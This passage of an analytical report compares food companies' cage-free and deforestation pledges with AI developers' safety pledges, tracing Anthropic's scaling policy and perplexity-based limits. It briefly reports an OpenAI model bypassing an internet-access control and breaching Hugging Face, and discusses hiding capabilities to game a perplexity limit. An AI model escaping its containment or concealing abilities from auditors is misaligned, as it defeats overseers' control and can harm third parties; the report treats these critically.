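| Beef | 39% | 7% |

The Accountability Framework initiative's *AFi-CDP Brief* (2026) gives a stricter count for 1,583 companies that disclosed data on these commodities. Only 120 of them (8%) reported that all the supply chains they disclosed were at least 90% clean.

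Reputation seems to affect which pledges companies make. Global Canopy's *Companies profit, forests fall* (2025) found that companies often had pledges only for the commodities under the most public scrutiny. But timber companies pledged as often as palm oil companies and reported far less success, so the rate of pledging is a poor guide to results.

The coming EU Deforestation Regulation appears to be pushing some companies to act. It will require them to trace goods to the place of production and show that no one cleared forest there after 2020. Sixty-eight of the 500 companies mention the law in documents about their efforts, and the share with no public system for tracing goods fell from 58% to 53% in a year. Global Canopy wants the law enforced, and some of these companies might have acted anyway. The pattern still fits the model because a future fine raises the expected cost of doing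 nothing. Repeated delays weaken that effect, and experts quoted in Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) said the delays make it harder for companies to decide what to build.

Soy traders also left a pledge together in January 2026, when their Brazilian association withdrew from the Amazon Soy Moratorium, an agreement not to trade soy from parts of the Amazon cleared after 2008. As long as every big trader took part, none could undercut the others with soy from newly cleared land. Twenty-seven of the 500 companies had relied on the moratorium in their own pledges, so the traders' exit made those pledges harder to keep.

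Companies don't seem to be reliable or unreliable across the board, judging by a rough comparison of these lists. If some companies simply made promises they didn't mean, the same ones should have poor records on both deforestation and animal welfare. A few do, including Subway and Inspire Brands, which have poor records on cage-free eggs and are among the 14 companies that weakened their deforestation efforts in 2025. But Costco, which almost kept its egg pledge, scores only 23% in Global Canopy's ranking, while Ahold Delhaize, which postponed its own by seven years, scores 41%. Sainsbury's abandoned its chicken pledge but has deforestation pledges for all nine commodities in the ranking.

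### Climate goals since 2024

Several large companies have openly retreated from climate goals. Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) reports that Shell dropped a 2035 target, BP abandoned a plan to cut oil and gas output by 2030, and Volvo and Air New Zealand weakened their goals. In early 2025 the meatpacker JBS said its 2040 net-zero target "was never a promise."

Most companies have not followed them. Among roughly 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies, the number with net-zero targets rose from 417 in December 2020 to 1,245 in 2025, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025). ESG Today's *82% of Companies Maintaining or Accelerating Climate Goals* reports a finding by the consultancy PwC that 82% of 3,547 companies had maintained or accelerated their climate goals over the past year.

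Such counts probably miss some of the retreat, because a company can leave its original pledge in place while quietly changing what it covers (Tatlow, 2026, *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*). Only 14 of Global Canopy's 500 companies weakened their deforestation efforts in 2025, but most of the 500 were far from ending deforestation in their supply chains. Companies evidently withdraw a pledge openly much less often than they fail to meet one without saying so.

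Investors may be one reason companies hesitate to act. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards, especially when the plans were credible. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently recognized which companies were serious and expected the cuts to cost those companies money. The researchers think some companies followed through because they expected to benefit once climate regulation arrived.

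### Comparisons within one company

The most useful comparisons are between parts of the same company, because they share a chief executive and often a pledge. Results differ between Unilever's operations in Europe and Asia, between Sam's Club and Walmart's main stores, and between Target's stores in states with and without sales bans.

Cost is the best-supported explanation of which pledges companies keep, provided it includes the sales a company would lose to cheaper rivals. It can explain these differences, but bad faith or a new chief executive can't easily do so, because the same people were responsible on both sides of each comparison. The threat of punishment seems to matter more for when companies act. Campaigners won earlier milestones from Ahold Delhaize, for example, but not an earlier final date.

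Even these comparisons cannot fully separate some explanations. Unilever probably faced both less public pressure over eggs in Asia and higher costs, and state laws both threaten Target with penalties and remove its cheaper competition. Cost and intention are even harder to separate, because a company that expected a pledge to be expensive may never have planned to keep it. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see what companies told their boards and suppliers when they signed. If the lawsuit against Aldi reaches the exchange of documents, it could provide that evidence for that company.

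## What AI developers pledged and what they have done

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made public safety pledges since 2023, mostly because governments asked for promises before they had laws ready. These companies have generally kept their pledges to publish information. But several have weakened or dropped their most demanding pledge, which was to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe.

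### Eight pledges to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight pledges to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and pay outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other four pledges were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

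None of the pledges had a deadline, though the White House said the companies would start "immediately". The first seven companies' pledges covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models trailed its competitors' had promised very little. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Much of the wording was also vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise such as to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

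*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight pledges into 30 parts and gave a company a point for each part its own documents showed it had fulfilled. Two researchers independently scored every part and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

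The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 (83%), Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, earned 13%. Results for the individual parts varied even more:

| Part of the pledges | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Report what the models should not be used for | 15 |
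| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The pledge to protect model weights had the lowest score of the eight, at 17%, and 11 companies got no points for it. Those 11 may have protected the weights without saying so, since only one of the pledges required companies to publish anything and a company has good reasons to keep its security measures private.

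The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated. Half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the pledges. They recommend that, six months after making a pledge, companies report what they have done, which would at least let outsiders check those reports.

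### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific set of pledges at a summit in Seoul. The British government later added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

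This pledge had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. It was easy for the leading developers to keep. Anthropic had released its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones before or around the time of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025.

Two other signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), still had no full published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Reviewers for the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, also found that a published framework may have little effect. The one from Elon Musk's company xAI has no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about releasing the model.

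Developers were slower to let governments test their models. At an earlier summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four of them agreed to give the British government access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly, which earned them the two points in the table for sharing information with governments.

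### A late report and a promise of computing power

The White House pledges included publishing a safety report with each significant new model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish a report until about three weeks later. Google had called the first release experimental. The delay was short, but people were already using the model, and a safety report is meant to let outsiders judge the risks before then.

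In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on making sure that AI systems much smarter than people would do what people intend. It gave itself four years and set up a team for the work. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

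OpenAI has until the middle of 2027 to keep this promise. But it doesn't appear to have published how much computing power the 20% came to or how much of that it has used. Unless it publishes these figures, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it kept the pledge, even after the deadline.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the best-documented history because the company publishes each version and explains what changed. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful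 models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up.

The policy did influence Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company introduced the stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biology and chemistry. But that month it also narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, which it called a minor revision. Anthropic no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders at all, whereas the earlier text had excluded only those working for a state.

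In October 2024, Anthropic had also listed its own shortfalls. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. Few companies volunteer this kind of information. Anthropic then lengthened the time between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

The policy's most significant update so far came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic promises to follow them only when it is confident that its main competitors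 are doing the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the US government had become more interested in competing than in regulating. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND, for example, had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

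Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider developers' safety pledges worthless. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and that people should hold it to account.

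Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy, and it withdrew its promise to pause before any situation required a pause, so it did not fail to carry the promise out. Its reasons are stronger as an argument about risk than as an excuse for withdrawing the promise. Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone and hoped governments would be helping by then, but the policy did not make the pause depend on that help. People who relied on the promise had good reason to think it applied whatever governments and competitors did.

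### Anthropic reaches a threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told investors it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, or if the company expects it to become so. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research caused much of the speedup. For example, if a normal year of progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to using 81 times as much (9 × 9), because it would contain two normal years of progress.

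Under the new policy, the finding requires Anthropic to keep records of all its critical AI development and search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also has to carry out ambitious security research, examine its models for hidden goals and report on all of this, with an outside reviewer, but it doesn't have to stop training. The previous version also had a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, with its own required safeguards. If the old promise had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to show that those safeguards were ready or pause training.

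The new reporting rules have produced some useful information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an unredacted version of part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that the public version understated how much research had sped up. The private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations thought it probably had not. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public, so outsiders still can't properly check the November finding.

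Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, but describes them as public goals rather than firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with five months of outside results. This was a difficult research goal, but Anthropic judged the result itself. Some goals were much easier, such as launching a set of security research projects, which it had done by April.

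On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nothing in the new policy required this, though Anthropic had added a sentence in April saying it remained free to pause. The decision suggests that a company can act cautiously after dropping a promise to do so. But the pause covers only releases, while the 2023 promise also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause at any time. Its chief executive still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

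### The AI Safety Index

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some developers now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

The institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

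| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Other six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ to D- |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ to F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- to F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- to F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ to F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

"Existential safety" means having a credible plan for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. Each of the nine companies had its lowest score, or tied for its lowest, in this area. The top three each had their highest score, or tied for their highest, in sharing information, which takes much less work than solving the control problem. The White House scores show a similar pattern, with companies doing well on describing their models.

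The experts based these grades on their own standards of good practice, not on how many pledges a company kept, so a company could keep every promise it made and still fail. Several of them are also well-known critics of the industry. One, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That overstates Anthropic's policy, which is to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. But he is right that Anthropic has given up its earlier promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors do.

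### New pledges in 2026

Developers have kept making new pledges while revising the old ones. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls on developers to monitor what their models can do, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing several of these things.

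President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. A developer could therefore hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. Desai's criticism is correct, although she runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

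A company can also have safety controls that don't work. The accord came after an OpenAI model bypassed a control meant to keep it off the internet and then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had such a control would have missed the problem.

In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for "responsible development", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reported this on December 4 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, so the agreement is too new to assess.

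### Which pledges the law now backs

Laws now require some of what developers first promised voluntarily, above all publishing a safety framework.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models at release, tell the state about serious incidents |
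| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with less time to report incidents |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 under the act's timetable | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft |

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following an official code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

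The United States has no comparable federal law. Trump opposes one, and Congress has tried but so far failed to override the states' AI laws. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a review of the most advanced models before release, but developers can choose whether to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In the United States, the promise to let the government test models is therefore still voluntary, and no law enforces OpenAI's 20% pledge or the old promises to pause.

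SB 53 comes closest to making a developer keep its pledges, because California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But the company writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic covers its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce some of the promises in that policy.

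## What the animal-welfare record predicts for AI safety pledges

The animal-welfare record suggests that AI developers will usually keep pledges to publish documents and usually drop pledges to stop work on a dangerous model, because outsiders can easily see whether a document exists but can hardly tell whether a company has reached the point at which it promised to stop. The record does not give a probability that either kind of pledge will be kept.

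### Checking a barn and checking a model

The table compares a cage-free pledge with three common AI safety pledges.

| Question | Buy only cage-free eggs | Publish a safety framework | Test models before release | Halt at a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the standard yes or no? | Yes | Yes, though a poor framework counts | Only if the pledge names the tests | Rarely, because test results need interpreting |
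| Who can observe it? | The company, its suppliers and auditors | Anyone | The developer and any testers it lets in | Mainly the developer's staff |
| Who defines the terms? | Mostly certifiers, welfare groups and some laws | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | The developer |
| Is there a date? | Usually a year | February 2025 for the Seoul signatories | Each release | No |
| Can an outsider measure progress? | Yes, if the company publishes a percentage | Little to measure | Only from what the developer publishes | Hardly |
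| Can a late company make good? | Yes, for future hens | Yes | Partly, but people are already using the model | Perhaps not |

A framework is the easiest of these pledges to check, even easier than a pledge to use cage-free eggs. Trackers mostly rely on the percentages that food companies report, but a supplier or an undercover investigator can look inside the barn.

The lack of a deadline matters most for the pledge to halt. A grocer that promised to go cage-free by 2025 had to explain itself when 2025 came, but a developer has nothing to explain until a model crosses the threshold, and it can withdraw the pledge before then. Anthropic withdrew its pledge less than nine months before it reported reaching one of its most serious thresholds, so a count of broken pledges would not include it.

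Even outsiders with unusual access struggle to judge thresholds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the testing organization METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it meant, whereas two auditors in a barn would seldom disagree about whether it had cages.

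Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If the evaluators can publish their findings, outsiders will be able to check some AI pledges about as well as cage-free ones.

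### Perplexity as a limit

The obvious number for food companies to report was the share of their eggs that were cage-free. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed whether AI developers could use a measure called perplexity in a similar way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means a better model. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants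 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted safeguards in place before each step up.

A limit of this kind would leave little time to react, whereas campaigners had years to notice that Walmart was falling behind. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models. Log perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects important new abilities as models enter the range between 0.70 and 0.68. If his range is on the same scale, OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to pass through it at the old pace and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

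Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Ahold Delhaize's target for the share of egg products on its shelves has a similar weakness, since a store can meet it without selling many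 fewer caged eggs.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude way to cheat on such a limit. If a model gives the letter Z no chance of appearing, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Food companies are tempted to make their figures look better than they are, whereas a developer near a limit would want its model to look worse. Auditors would have to read the training code and try to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

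Companies are also hard to compare because they split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 140 on the logarithmic scale. If one model splits the passage into 140 tokens, its average error per token is 1.0. If the other splits it into 200, its average is 0.7, and it appears much closer to the limit. An auditor could fix this fairly easily by dividing by the number of characters instead.

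Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, partly because a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. That seems right, as long as someone independent decides whether a company has crossed the limit, but Pachocki did not say who would decide.

A pledge that limits work rather than models must also define which work counts, and that is difficult. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that companies could not escape by relabeling their work. Smithfield managed to relabel a metal stall, which is much easier to recognize than a research project that improves capabilities. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety research.

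### The argument from eggs to AI

Some people who know the cage-free campaigns well have suggested copying them for AI safety. Jamie Harris argued in *Corporate campaigns work* (2023) that AI safety had expert institutes and street protesters but lacked groups with permanent staff who kept up pressure on particular companies. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a more qualified case in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He put compliance with cage-free pledges at about 50%, "maybe more", and recommended a "similar but not identical" approach to AI. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not neutral.

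Harris and Karnofsky were mainly discussing whether pressure can change companies. The argument about whether developers will keep their pledges goes like this:

1. Companies keep pledges more often when the duty is simple, visible to outsiders, affordable and backed by law.
2. Many AI safety pledges lack these features.
3. Developers will therefore keep those pledges less often.

The egg and chicken record supports only part of the first premise. There is good evidence that cost affects whether companies keep their pledges, and fairly good evidence that law does. The evidence is weaker for simplicity, because Dutch supermarkets adopted a chicken standard with several requirements. It is weakest for visibility, since nobody has shown that public reporting makes companies comply. If AI developers behave like food companies, the main reason they might break a promise to halt is that halting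 is expensive, and better monitoring alone would not make them keep it.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the pledge. Publishing a framework is simple, visible and cheap, and California now requires the largest developers to do it. Karnofsky thinks many other useful measures could also be cheap, but that someone has to develop them first, just as advocates had to develop the cage-free standard before asking companies to adopt it.

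A former Humane League campaigner who replied to Harris was less optimistic about cost. The campaigner argued that a company that goes cage-free pays a modest, predictable premium for one ingredient, while an AI developer that falls slightly behind could lose far more, perhaps without a clear limit. But the campaigner later accepted Harris's point that fierce competition also makes disruption from a campaign more expensive.

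Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of delay costs a developer $500 million and that a campaign could drive away enough engineers to delay its next model by a month. An extra week of testing would cost about $115 million, less than the campaign could, so the developer should agree to it. A six-month halt would cost $3 billion, so the developer should refuse and put up with the campaign. Competition can therefore help campaigners who ask for cheap measures, but it makes a halt much harder to win.

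The campaigner's other worry was that AI pledges were vague and that no trusted body existed to define them. Animal groups had a similar problem when they didn't know which chicken breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier approved after further research. AI developers could likewise promise to run whatever tests an independent body approved. Companies have mostly not switched breeds, so this wording doesn't guarantee results, but it removes the excuse that nobody knew what to do.

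Karnofsky now prefers vaguer pledges, because the field changes quickly and people will still ask whether the company is meeting them. The food industry gives some reason to doubt this. *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments* found that "wiggle room" in a pledge's wording could later help a company get out of it with less damage to its reputation. Karnofsky is more convincing when he says pledges work best if they are difficult but achievable. For example, Anthropic's security team said it could not meet the new safety policy without more people, and it got them.

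The argument therefore works for pledges that are expensive and have no law behind them, but not for AI safety pledges in general.

### What is different about AI developers

There are far fewer leading AI developers than food companies. More than 2,750 companies have made cage-free pledges, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers. Campaigners could watch all nine, and a developer that missed a deadline would not go unnoticed among hundreds of others that had missed it too.

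But with so few companies, each one that refuses can do more damage. If nine of ten equally large grocers go cage-free, 90% of the hens are out of cages, but a terrorist can use the one AI developer in ten that doesn't stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, worried that the least careful company might determine the outcome. Karnofsky replied that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and that well-behaved AI systems could help detect and stop dangerous ones. His answer is reasonable for some risks but weaker for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

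Another difference is that AI developers compete for researchers by saying they care about safety, while few people take a job at a supermarket because of its egg policy. Those researchers can speak publicly, as Jan Leike did about OpenAI's computing power. Karnofsky therefore expects that news coverage affecting how employees see their company will work better than ten people protesting outside. Wiblin's counterexample was xAI, which was still operating and apparently still hiring after its model called itself Hitler. Pressure through staff probably works best on companies whose employees already care about safety.

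Tyler Johnston, who moved from animal advocacy to campaigning on AI, chose Cognition as an early target because a company that small could not easily ignore him. Animal groups had grown in a similar way, campaigning first against local restaurants that served foie gras and eventually against McDonald's. Johnston also warns that pressure can reward a company for improving its image without improving its conduct. One AI campaign, for example, ran advertisements quoting AI developers' leaders on the risk of catastrophe, which could discourage those leaders from discussing the risk publicly.

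Developers also have a stronger interest than food companies in achieving what their pledges are for. Many AI executives say their own products could be catastrophic, whereas caged hens do not endanger the people who run a grocery chain. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause releases, which its policy did not require, is some evidence that this concern affects what developers do. But Karnofsky thinks many people in AI do not want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. Concern about safety can also be a reason to drop a pledge, as in Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

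Competition also puts more pressure on AI developers than on grocers. A grocer that goes cage-free alone may lose egg sales but still sells everything else, while a developer that halts alone might lose its best researchers and its place among the leaders. Developers are therefore less likely to keep a promise to halt than food companies are to keep even the promise to change chicken breeds.

Finally, a late food company can still do most of what it promised. If Ahold Delhaize goes cage-free in 2032, hens hatched that year will benefit, though earlier ones will have lived in cages. If someone steals a dangerous model because its developer was late with security, a new campaign cannot get every copy back. A given fulfillment rate is therefore less reassuring for AI safety pledges, though this difference doesn't make developers more likely to break them. Advocates could reasonably celebrate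 cage-free campaigns that succeeded only half the time, but it could be a disaster if developers halted at only half of the truly dangerous thresholds.

### Why 64% and 6% do not carry over

The 64% and 6% rates should not be read as the chances that developers will keep simple and difficult safety pledges. The 64% covers all cage-free pledges, but companies have met 93% of those due before 2025 and only about a third of those due in 2025. It will also rise as late companies finish. It is unclear which of these figures would apply to a pledge with no deadline.

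The small number of developers also makes the outcome hard to predict. Even if each of nine developers had a 64% chance of keeping a pledge, independently of the others, it would not be surprising if anywhere from three to eight kept theirs. In practice, developers watch and copy one another, which widens the range.

What can carry over is a rough order, based mostly on cost and legal backing. From most to least likely to be kept, it would be:

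1. Publish a safety framework or a report on a new model.
2. Have the developer's own staff test a model before release.
3. Let outsiders test it before release.
4. Spend a fixed share of computing power on safety, or protect models against the most capable attackers.
5. Halt development alone.

The top and bottom of this list are better supported than the middle. Security, for instance, is expensive, but a developer wants to keep competitors from stealing its models, so it may do more to keep a security pledge than a food company would to keep a pledge on hen welfare.

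### Five predictions

The order is useful only if evidence could prove it wrong. The table lists five predictions, what would disprove each, and how each fits the AI record so far.

| Prediction | What would disprove it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep pledges to publish more often than pledges that limit what they build | By the end of 2028, they have missed a larger share of the publishing pledges | Fits: all 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, while four leading developers weakened or dropped promises to pause |
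| Developers will usually rewrite an expensive pledge before it binds them | By the end of 2028, most expensive pledges that failed did so with their wording unchanged | Fits Anthropic's changes on security and pausing |
| Every developer that California's law covers will have a published framework by the end of 2027 | One of them still has none | Too early to judge |
| After one leading developer drops a major pledge, another will follow within a year | None does | Several have retreated on pausing, but perhaps for the same reasons rather than by imitation |
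| No developer will halt training alone for six months to keep a pledge while a close competitor continues | One does | Fits: no known case |

The matches so far are weak evidence, because the predictions were made to fit events that had mostly already happened. Pledges whose results are still unknown will be a better test. For example, OpenAI's promise of computing power runs until the middle of 2027, and the order above suggests that OpenAI will not publish enough for anyone to confirm that it kept the promise.

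Karnofsky's account of safety frameworks gives a more specific reason for the prediction about halting. He says METR's original plan let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally poorly protected models, as long as it was open about what it was doing. In July 2025 he said that some companies had nevertheless made promises they "wouldn't actually adhere to", and that the next policies should drop some of the language about pausing alone. Anthropic dropped some of that language seven months later.

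A long halt by Anthropic would be informative even if no pledge required it. If the company extended its current pause to cover training and kept it up for six months while OpenAI continued, the prediction in the table would technically still hold. But the halt would suggest that a developer's own fear of its models can outweigh the disadvantage of falling behind, which the egg industry's record gives no reason to expect.
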